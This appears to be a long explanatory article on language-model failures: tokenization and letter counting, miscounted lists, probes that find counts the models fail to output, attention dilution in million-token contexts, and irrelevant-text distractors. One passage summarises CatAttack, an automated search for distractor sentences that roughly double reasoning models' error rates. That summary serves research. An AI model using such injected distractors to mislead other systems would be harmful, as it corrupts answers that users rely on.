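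The other possibility is that the problem needs a longer chain than the model can write. GPT-5.4 can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one response. If each row of the swap table takes about ten tokens, that is enough for 12,800 swaps. For the street-map problem, the method behind Merrill and Sabharwal's proof needs about *n*² tokens, so it would reach the limit at an input length of roughly 360, although a model may know a shorter method. Few everyday questions need nearly this many tokens. If a reasoning model loses track of an object after 20 swaps, with every row written out and plenty of tokens left, the depth of the network is probably not the cause.

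## Tokenization and counting errors

Even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" has two r's. Counting them takes very few steps, so a shortage of computation is unlikely to explain the error. The popular explanation is that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

### How a word becomes tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text before the network is trained. It starts with single characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text), then repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens and adds the result to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is large enough. If the sample contains "raw" four times, "straw" three times, and "rat" and "stem" twice each, the first merge is "r" and "a", which appear together nine times.

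| Merge | raw | straw | rat | stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | r·a·w | s·t·r·a·w | r·a·t | s·t·e·m |
| r + a (9 times) | ra·w | s·t·ra·w | ra·t | s·t·e·m |
| ra + w (7 times) | raw | s·t·raw | ra·t | s·t·e·m |
| s + t (5 times) | raw | st·raw | ra·t | st·e·m |

A fourth merge would turn "straw" into a single token. Real vocabularies are much larger, and *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-4o's at about 200,000 tokens. Common strings get their own tokens whether or not they are meaningful units, so "measurement" is one token in GPT-4o while "girlfriend" is two. Tokens make models faster, because a model that wrote letter by letter would need many more forward passes for the same answer.

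GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network has to learn in training that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two. Capital letters, spaces and punctuation change how the tokenizer splits the word, so the network has to learn its spelling many times. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry" that together use 22 different tokens.

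### A limit of perception

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this failure is more like a limit of perception than a limit of thought, so it is weak evidence about what a model can work out. Similarly, someone who hears "strawberry" over the telephone doesn't see the letters and has to remember the spelling. If they said the word had two r's, we would doubt their spelling before we doubted their ability to count.

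Someone who only hears a word can still count its letters if they can spell it, and language models can often spell. McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models from 2023 and 2024 and found that they robustly encoded the spelling of their tokens. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, examined the internals of 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could partly recover a word's first, last and most frequent letters, even when the prompt had nothing to do with spelling. About 70% of this information was already in the vector that the network looks up for each token, before any layer had processed it.

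If a model has never learned how a token is spelled, it miscounts the letters out of ignorance. The miscount is probably a slip if the model can spell the word but gets the count wrong when it has to answer at once. An experimenter can tell these apart by asking the model to spell the word first, with each letter as a separate token, so that the letters are in its context when it counts.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on words of 4 to 10 letters. When the models counted a given letter, their accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (an average correlation of −0.05). It fell more clearly with the length of the word (−0.21) and with the true count (−0.31). If models miscounted mainly because tokens hide letters, errors should also depend on how the tokenizer splits a word.

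Locating a letter was harder than counting letters, and tokens mattered more. GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89% of the time but located a letter's first occurrence only 65% of the time. Of the properties that Uzan and Pinter measured, the length of the token containing the letter best predicted GPT-4o's errors on this task. This makes sense, because a model can count r's if it has learned how many each token contains, but to locate one it also needs the order of the letters.

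### Digits and rare tokens

Tokenization can also interfere with arithmetic. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234567 into "123", "456" and "7", and 89012 into "890" and "12". To add the two numbers, the network has to combine the "7" with only the second digit of "12", and the other groups are also misaligned. Grouping from the right gives "1", "234" and "567" for the first number and "89" and "012" for the second, which line up like the columns in written addition. Commas can force this grouping without supplying any arithmetic, so inserting them is a fair constraint-removal test. Raju and Netrapalli's success with labelled digits in multiplication likewise suggests that tokenization can interfere with arithmetic, although their prompt also taught the model a method.

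Tokens that the network hardly saw in training cause a different problem. If developers build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the network on another, a string can be common enough in the first to get its own token but almost never appear in the second. Training then barely changes that token's vector, which stays close to its random starting value and contains little information about spelling or meaning. The resulting failure is closer to a gap in knowledge than to a slip, but the gap may be limited to the token. If the model can handle the same string once hyphens break it into common tokens, the text itself was not the problem. Rabe and colleagues tried adding one shared vector to every token, which could help tokens that training rarely updates. This slightly improved their smallest models' predictions but not those of models with around 425 and 816 million parameters.

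### Counting items in plain view

Letter counting combines recalling a spelling with counting. Counting the words in a list doesn't require recalling spellings, because every item is in the prompt. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt showed a list of 3 to 15 items in brackets and asked for the number of items as a single integer. Each list contained one of five kinds of item: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings such as "7nyh5". The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

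The models failed in different ways, and lists with more tokens per item were not harder. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if tokenization were the cause. The table shows accuracy on two kinds of list and the typical wrong answer on lists of common words.

| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number |
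| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Slightly too high |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | A nearby even number |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |

Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Its accuracy rose back to 75% at twelve words. Attention spreading more thinly over longer lists would not produce this drop and recovery. Tokenization would not either, since each common word in Ait Hou and colleagues' sample lists is a single token for this model.

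All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This rules out the simple idea that more tokens make counting harder. The input may still contribute to the errors, because the strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to keep apart. In another test, Qwen 2.5 32B was given lists with one two-word item, such as "new york". For lists with an even number of items, it gave the number of items 65–78% of the time and the number of separate words at most 12.5% of the time, so it wasn't just counting the pieces between spaces.

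When Ait Hou and colleagues told three of the models to list the items before giving the total, the errors nearly disappeared. On lists of 10 to 15 items, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B reached about 98–100% accuracy, and OLMo 2 32B at least 97%. The items were spelled the same as before and the prompt supplied no part of the count, so this is good evidence that the earlier errors were slips. Listing the items also let the models do more computation before answering, which may be why it worked. But more computation isn't always enough. R1-Distill, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning, did so in the main test and still got more than half of the common-word lists wrong.

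The errors could also affect practical tasks. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked for the number of arguments a model would pass to a software tool, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B still turned odd numbers into even ones.

### What a probe can show

To find out whether the count was missing inside the models, Ait Hou and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the count from the vector *h* at the position where the model produces its answer:

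$$\hat{n} = w \cdot h + b$$

They fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* on lists of known length, made up of common words, then tested the probe on new lists, rounding its output to a whole number. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. A probe trained on shuffled counts was right about 7% of the time. A probe trained to predict the model's own answer was right in only 40% to 76% of the same cases, so the true count was easier to recover than the wrong answer.

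A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe also learns from hundreds of labelled examples, which the model never gets. It may be detecting something correlated with the count rather than the count itself. For example, in a list where each word is one token, the count equals the list's length in tokens, and shuffling the labels doesn't test for this. A probe trained only on lists of up to ten items estimated about ten for every longer list, so it was not a general measure of quantity.

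Acharya and colleagues show how much such shortcuts can matter. In their first test of letter counting, only 2 of the 16 models seemed to contain more information about the count than a simple predictor could get from the word alone. Long words tend to contain a letter more often, so word length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common answer. They then rebuilt the test so that length, repeated letters and the choice of letter revealed almost nothing about the count. With three worked examples in the prompt, 14 of the 16 models passed. Most of these models contain some information about letter counts, but a careless probe can give a misleading idea of how much.

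### Counts that later layers override

Several researchers have tried to find where in the network the count is lost. A common tool is the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer to show which token would score highest if processing stopped there.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines letter counting in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts whose answers were 1, 2 or 3, the models did little better than chance, and the Qwen and Gemma models usually answered 1. Yet in most layers, a probe could read the count from a word's last token more than 80% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe was less accurate at the position where the model answers, so some of the information had not arrived there. The logit lens showed the last layers moving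 probability away from the right answer, and in the final layer the model's default answer gained about 30 percentage points. Datta and colleagues kept test words out of training but ran no control for shortcuts such as word length, so the probe result needs some caution.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) used lists in which every item was a single token, so tokenization could not have caused the errors. Asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten, Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Venkatesh traced the 1B Llama's wrong answer to the feed-forward part of one late layer and concluded that this part overwrites a correct count. It fairly clearly writes the 8, but the leading number just before it was 12 whether the list had eight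 words or fifteen, and switching it off never corrected a wrong answer. The probe that found the correct count was trained on only 13 prompts, and each extra "apple" also made the prompt longer, so the probe may have detected length instead of count.

Changing the separators between words gives better evidence. Llama 3.2 3B counted all ten words when Venkatesh separated them with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces. None of these changes revealed the answer, so the model could count to ten and the original format had interfered.

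Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a geometric explanation. A model's score for the digit *d* is the product of an output vector *u* for that digit and the final internal vector *h*. If *h* moves a distance δ in the direction that encodes the count, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_d = \delta\,|u_d|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between that direction and the output vector. Garcia found cosines of at most 0.032, so even a large change in the encoded count would hardly affect the digit scores. However, two random directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The measurement therefore shows that the count has no special connection to the digits, not that anything pushes them apart.

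Garcia first retrained only Qwen3-8B's output vectors for nine digits. In next-token tests, this raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model could choose only among digits, and from 0% to 60% when it could choose any token. But when the model wrote its answer freely, accuracy fell from 7% to 0%. Retraining a small part of the attention weights, by contrast, raised free-writing accuracy from 7% to 83%. This suggests that the count was not reaching the output properly, but the model practised counting during this retraining, so it may have learned part of the skill then. The unmodified model's accuracy also varied widely, from 0.1% to 39%, depending on the prompt format and how much it could write.

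Models can make the same error for different reasons. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late feed-forward part, which corrected 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors on odd-length lists but only about 5% of Gemma 2 27B's. In Qwen, the change also corrected 84 answers and spoiled 182. The part that produces the wrong answers evidently helps produce right ones too, so it probably doesn't just interfere with a separate counting ability.

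The popular account is therefore too broad. In some failures that people blame on tokenization, the model represents the quantity but fails to express it. The evidence for this is strongest for lists, where writing out the items was enough to correct the answers, and weaker for letters, where the model also has to recall the spelling. All of this evidence comes from small or older open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

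### Why a particular wrong number wins

McCoy and colleagues trace such errors to the task that takes up most of a model's training, which is predicting the next word of internet text. A model trained this way should favour likely text even when a question has only one right answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

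The frequency of a number in text can change the model's answer only if the model gives some weight to wrong counts, which in practice it does. Suppose that for a list of 29 words it gives a weight of 0.6 to 29 and 0.4 to 30, and that "30" is three times as common in text as "29". Multiplying each weight by the number's relative frequency gives 0.6 for 29 and 1.2 for 30, so the model answers 30.

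McCoy and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to count words more accurately when the answer was a common number. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, and GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common a number is (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70 in absolute value). GPT-4 also did better on other tasks when the correct output was likely. It could reverse a list of words 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% of the time if it was an unlikely one. In one case, it decoded a message saying that names were "chanted" for security reasons, but replaced "chanted" with "changed".

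This would explain why a model gives a familiar number when its count is only partly readable, but it doesn't account for every model's most common errors. Ait Hou and colleagues counted how often each number appeared in 50,000 of OLMo's training documents. The frequencies predicted its accuracy overall, but not for lists of eight or more items, where most of its errors occurred. Later training also matters. Qwen 2.5 32B already had a gap between even and odd lengths before it was trained to follow instructions, and the gap grew from 47 to 77 percentage points afterwards.

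### Spelling and counting in newer models

The best models now do well on questions about written English. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested 119 models on 137 questions from early reading lessons in Britain, about topics such as which sounds letters represent. Frontier models scored above 90%, while models small enough for phones and tablets averaged 47%. But knowing these rules is a different skill from counting letters. None of the counting studies above includes a frontier model from late 2026, so they don't show how often such models still miscount when they answer immediately.

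Part of the improvement on the strawberry question may come from training on the question itself. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading chatbots answered it correctly, but that small variations, such as misspelling the word with an extra r, could still make ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini answer wrongly. In January 2026 they found signs that developers had trained models on the famous example. The evidence comes from a few hand-picked conversations, which show that the weakness persisted but not how common it was.

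Training a model to count one letter can also improve its counting of another. Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o to count r's in several thousand words and tested it on 7,790 others. Its error rate for r fell from 15.3% to 0.7%. Errors also fell from 11.8% to 1.6% for m, which it was not trained to count, but only from 13.0% to 12.6% for a. Memorising how many r's each token contains would not explain the improvement on m, and a model that had learned to count letters in general should have improved much more on a.

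Models that read bytes instead of tokens would have direct access to every letter, but they need much more computation because the same text becomes a longer sequence. Rabe and colleagues report no counting scores for such models. As a compromise, they added information about each token's spelling to its vector. In a model with about 800 million parameters, trained from scratch, this raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither version could spell a single word backwards. Byte-level models would probably make fewer spelling mistakes, but they would still have to count, and several of the models above miscounted lists in which every item was a single token.

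## Long contexts and irrelevant material

The longest list in Ait Hou and colleagues' counting experiments had 15 items. Models now accept inputs of about a million tokens, and people fill them with contracts, code and records of long conversations. A model may fail to find the passage it needs in such an input, or may find it but reason about it worse than it would in a short prompt. A distractor can mislead a model even in a short input.

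### How attention thins out

Suppose that one token in a context of *n* tokens is relevant. Its attention score is higher by *d* than the scores of the other *n* − 1 tokens, which are all equal. The softmax then gives the relevant token a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + n - 1}$$

With a gap of 8, the relevant token counts for about 2,981 times as much as any other token. Among 1,000 tokens, that is enough for three quarters of the attention. Among 100,000 tokens, the same gap leaves it with only 3%, because the others outweigh it together. This effect is called attention dilution. Solving the formula for *d* gives the gap needed to hold the weight at a chosen level:

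$$d = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

| Tokens in the context | Weight with a gap of 8 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

The gap has to grow by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in context length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement and suggests that ordinary training may not lead models to meet it when relevant facts are scattered through a lot of filler.

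If attention scores are bounded, dilution is inevitable as the context grows. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) shows that when every score lies between −*B* and *B*, no single weight can exceed e²ᴮ/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. This bound is informative only when *n* is much larger than e²ᴮ, which is about 22,000 for *B* = 5 and 8.9 million for *B* = 8. The second figure exceeds almost any current context window, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a model with sharp attention has a problem at a million tokens.

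### Why real models do better than the formula

The formula assumes that all the irrelevant tokens compete equally well, and in real text most of them don't. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a version that counts only close competitors. If at least *m* tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, its weight is at most

$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

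Suppose that only 50 of the 100,000 tokens score 8 below the relevant one and the rest score 20 below. The relevant token then gets a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.03. The length of the context matters less than how much of it looks relevant, so a thousand pages about other subjects may do less harm than ten pages about nearly the same thing.

A model also has many heads in many layers, and a few of them may be enough to pick out the right passage. A small weight isn't always harmful either, because transformers normally rescale each vector to a standard size, which can amplify a weak signal. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) examines a simple memory task in which a model has to recall the last value written. On that task, dilution doesn't affect the final prediction as long as the number of competing entries stays small, however long the sequence is.

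Dilution does occur in trained models, though. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a query, then write the code number of the document that best answers the query. On a set of web searches, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with about 45,000 tokens of documents to 0.2% with about a million. In one of the later layers, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as irrelevant documents replaced it, while the total size of the output barely changed.

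Some individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. As with the miscounted lists, part of the information was inside the network but did not reach the answer. The heads also became less accurate as the collection grew, so the loss of information between the heads and the answer was only part of the problem.

Gollapudi and colleagues then multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents to counter the dilution. In the simple formula, multiplying a gap of *c* by ln *n* turns e^*c* into *n*^*c*, which grows at least as fast as the number of competitors, *n* − 1, whenever *c* is at least 1. They also restricted the middle layers to a selection of the documents. Together, the changes raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20%. A conventional search model built on the same network reached only 20.2%, because the collection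 contained many documents chosen to resemble the right one.

This is good evidence that dilution was the main reason this model fell so far behind the conventional one, but weaker evidence about models trained on long inputs. Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000. MSA-4B, a larger model trained for long contexts, got 16% right on collections of the same size without their changes.

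### Failing to find the passage

The best-known early study is *Lost in the Middle*, which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo could do worse with the answer in the middle than with no documents. Two years later, Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they still became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

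Tests that hide one odd sentence in a long text have become too easy, so developers now use harder ones. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test in which the same request recurs throughout a long synthetic conversation, and the model has to retrieve the response to one particular instance. The eight-needle version has eight instances, so the model might have to reproduce the third of eight poems on the same subject. Dilution should be severe here because the wrong poems match the query almost as well as the right one.

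The table shows scores on this version. The first three are for inputs of a million tokens and come from Buntz (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*. The GPT-5.4 score comes from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the others come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
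| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 77% with 128,000 tokens, so most of its loss came from the longer input. GPT-6 Astra, released ten months later, had almost no such loss, so a permanent property of transformers was not what held the earlier models back. We can't tell from the scores alone whether developers changed the attention mechanism or the training. Muse Spark's jump from 55.5% to 98.1% between two point releases looks more like the result of a change in training, but that is a guess.

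Synthetic tests may also overstate the models' abilities. MSA-4B was nearly perfect on the needle tests in RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, but in Gollapudi and colleagues' web searches its score fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16% with 10,000. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a model with sparse attention scored 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens. But the same model scored 68% on LongBench v2, which is closer to real document work.

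Finding one passage is also easier than using many. In the GraphWalks test, the prompt lists the connections in a large network. According to Agentpedia, which reports figures from Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to name the points that lead directly to a given point. When it had to search outwards through the network step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Small lookup errors that build up over the steps could explain much of the difference between the two tasks.

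Bansal and colleagues tested whether a long chain of thought can make up for weak retrieval, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to find a one-line bug in code, and in another, a single faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. The bug or faulty entry stayed the same while the surrounding material grew. Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs got longer. Writing out reasoning helped with short inputs, but the benefit almost disappeared with long ones.

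They also prove, for a single attention layer, that a newly written token can carry information from the relevant passage only in proportion to the attention it gives that passage. A longer chain of thought won't help unless some token in it attends strongly to the line with the bug. Once one does, the model can copy that line into its reasoning, where it is nearby and easy to find again.

As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues briefly trained the model on random stretches of the prompt, changing only the matrices that produce the queries and leaving the stored keys and values as they were. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on selections from two benchmarks of real documents. The experiment comes close to a fair constraint-removal test, because the extra training used only text that the model already had, without any answers. But it also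 changed the model's weights, so some of the improvement may come from general adaptation to the document's style.

### Finding the passage and still reasoning worse

A model can retrieve the relevant information from a long context and still give a wrong answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. The problems came from tests of school maths, general knowledge and programming, and from a simple task that gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

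Du and colleagues tested five models and report accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85%. The smallest and largest drops were both in the two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama could still recite 97% of the general-knowledge problems exactly, the same share as without the essays, but its accuracy on these problems fell from 63% to 39%. Its accuracy on the sums fell from 96% to 11%.

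The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums, and Mistral lost 30 on school maths. One of the errors is hard to describe as a failure to find the passage. The prompt stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 equals x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model wrote that x2 is 100, then concluded that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

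Two further tests separate the possible causes:

- **Evidence next to the question.** Du and colleagues put the spaces first, so that the evidence came immediately before the question. The losses were smaller but did not disappear. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 20 points on the sums and Mistral lost 17.
- **Masked filler.** They left the filler between the evidence and the question but blocked the model from attending to it. Llama lost 50 points on the sums and Mistral lost 34.

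Dilution can't explain the losses with masked filler, since masked tokens get no attention weight. The only remaining change was the greater distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues suggest, following earlier work, that training gives models a positional bias, which would make this a learned weakness. Distance can't explain the losses in the test with the evidence next to the question, but thousands of spaces could still take attention there.

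Each test therefore left one effect of length in place. Both models represent position by the distance between tokens, so masking filler before the evidence would have left nearly the same computation as in the short prompt. "Length alone" is best understood as at least two separate effects. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and some scores vary irregularly. Mistral, for example, did slightly better on the sums with 18,750 spaces before the evidence than with none.

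A model that can recite a passage perfectly when told to may still give it too little attention while solving a problem. A remedy from Du and colleagues fits this interpretation. They first had the model copy out the relevant material, then gave it a new prompt with only the copied text and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%.

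The model itself wrote the text that replaced the long context, so the experimenters supplied no facts or method. Most of the failures that disappeared were therefore probably slips. A little of the gain was unrelated to length, since the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler.

The larger commercial models were more robust. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length when spaces separated the evidence from the question. On school maths, GPT-4o lost 7 points with 30,000 spaces, while Gemini gained 6. A Claude model's score on general knowledge fell by 67.6 points, to about 15%. Guessing would have scored 25% on these four-option questions, so the result suggests refusals or unreadable answers more than poor reasoning. Copying out the evidence first raised GPT-4o's score by at most about four points on RULER's questions about documents. All of these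 models are at least a year old, so the experiments are better evidence of how length can hurt performance than of how much it does so now.

### When irrelevant text changes the answer

Irrelevant information can make a model less accurate even in a prompt of a few lines. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, and the models of the time became much less accurate. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

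*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) included a harder version of the test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Showing the models worked examples of the same problem without the extra clause made little difference, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that the models lacked real mathematical reasoning.

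Irrelevant text can mislead reasoning models too. In 2025, Rajeev and colleagues described CatAttack, an automated search for irrelevant text that leads models to wrong answers. They found sentences that caused errors on many different problems. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives to a maths problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) varied how long models reasoned. In one problem, you have a cat and a dog and must work out how many animals you have, but the prompt also includes a made-up probability about the animals' weights. Claude models were more likely to get such questions wrong when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less affected by the irrelevant details. So longer reasoning, which makes up for a transformer's fixed depth, can also give the model more opportunities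 to use irrelevant numbers in its answer.

Lee, Jo and colleagues ran a broader test in *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026). They took 11 existing benchmarks and added a random document, a random chat history, or a text that another model had written to resemble the question. They removed any added text that would help answer the question. The table shows some of the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest of their seven models on the clean versions.

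| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Questions that combine several documents | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Customer service for a shop, with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

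Adding similar text hardly affected scores on competition maths but greatly lowered them on questions about documents. A maths problem contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas in the document task the model has to decide which texts to rely on. A passage written to resemble the evidence is hard to distinguish from it, so some of these errors may come from poor judgement about sources, which is closer to ignorance than to a lapse of attention.

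Lee and colleagues report that performance fell by up to 80%, but they averaged the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest one. The 80% drop was for a small model whose score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its arithmetic mean fell by about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80 to 57.

They also write that random distractors can make models misaligned, and mention the fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the social-bias questions. But the similar text caused that fall, and a random document reduced the score only to 90.0. Biased answers that depend on an unrelated page in the prompt are a problem worth fixing, but they are poor evidence that the model has a wrong goal.

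The effect of the added text seems to depend on more than its length. Lee and colleagues found that the distractors most similar to the question were associated with the lowest accuracy and the longest reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning. In a small Qwen model, attention to the distractor was also much stronger in wrong answers than in right ones. This fits the dilution formula, in which close competitors take most of the attention weight. It doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors, since a model that has already begun to reason incorrectly will naturally keep returning to the text that misled it.

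Models that could call a search tool or a calculator did better than models without tools on the clean benchmarks but worse on the noisy ones. An early mistake based on a distractor can shape the next search, which brings in more irrelevant text.

### Whether distraction is built in or learned

Softmax attention gives a weight above zero to every token a head can see, so a transformer can't completely ignore a sentence unless a mask or selection step excludes it. If this were the main cause of distraction, distraction would be a performance limit of the architecture, and better training would help only a little.

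The alternative explanation is that models learn from their training data to use irrelevant material. School and exam problems rarely state a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them gets more answers right if it assumes that every number matters. That assumption leads it to subtract the five small kiwis. If this is right, training on problems with irrelevant facts should correct the assumption without any change to the architecture.

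Lee and colleagues tried this with three open models. They built a set of training problems with distractors and compared several ways of using it. Training the models to imitate correct answers usually made them worse. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer generally helped, although models often got the reward without filtering out the distractors. Adding a reward for quoting the useful part of the input during the reasoning worked best. The table shows the harmonic mean of the 11 scores with similar text added.

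| Model | Before training | Final answer rewarded | Useful quotation also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(A larger gain that they report for Qwen3 4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, can't be right. The 11 scores behind the second number have an ordinary average of only 51, which a harmonic mean can never exceed. Their harmonic mean is about 45.)

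The models kept the same architecture throughout, so at least part of their weakness with noisy inputs was learned. The reward for quotation also reduced the share of chains of thought that followed a distractor, which is more direct evidence than the scores. But the training also improved results on clean problems, so some of the gain may reflect better problem solving. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same problems, adding irrelevant facts for only one. If the weakness is learned, the gap between clean and noisy scores should shrink only in that copy.

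The experiments on dilution support the opposite conclusion, since Gollapudi and colleagues closed nearly all of the gap between their model and a conventional search model at a million tokens by changing the attention mechanism. Dilution is a plausible cause of failures in very long inputs like theirs, which contained thousands of competing documents, but it can hardly explain why a model subtracts five kiwis in a fifty-word problem with only one misleading clause.

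Similar-looking documents remain difficult even after training. On questions that required combining several news articles, Qwen3 4B trained with both rewards scored 72.4% when Lee and colleagues added a random document and 32.0% when they added a similar text. Before training, it had scored 29.0% with the similar text. Either the model needed much more practice at telling such texts apart, or this kind of training doesn't fix this part of the problem.

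## Sampling noise and inconsistent answers

A model can also answer a short, clean prompt correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. The most obvious cause is that the software draws each token at random. In the date question, the draw produced a wrong answer 16% of the time at a temperature of 1, even though "48" was the most likely token. But random draws can cause this inconsistency only where the model gives wrong tokens a substantial probability. If "47" and "49" had both scored 10 points below "48", the software would draw one of them about once in 11,000 tries.

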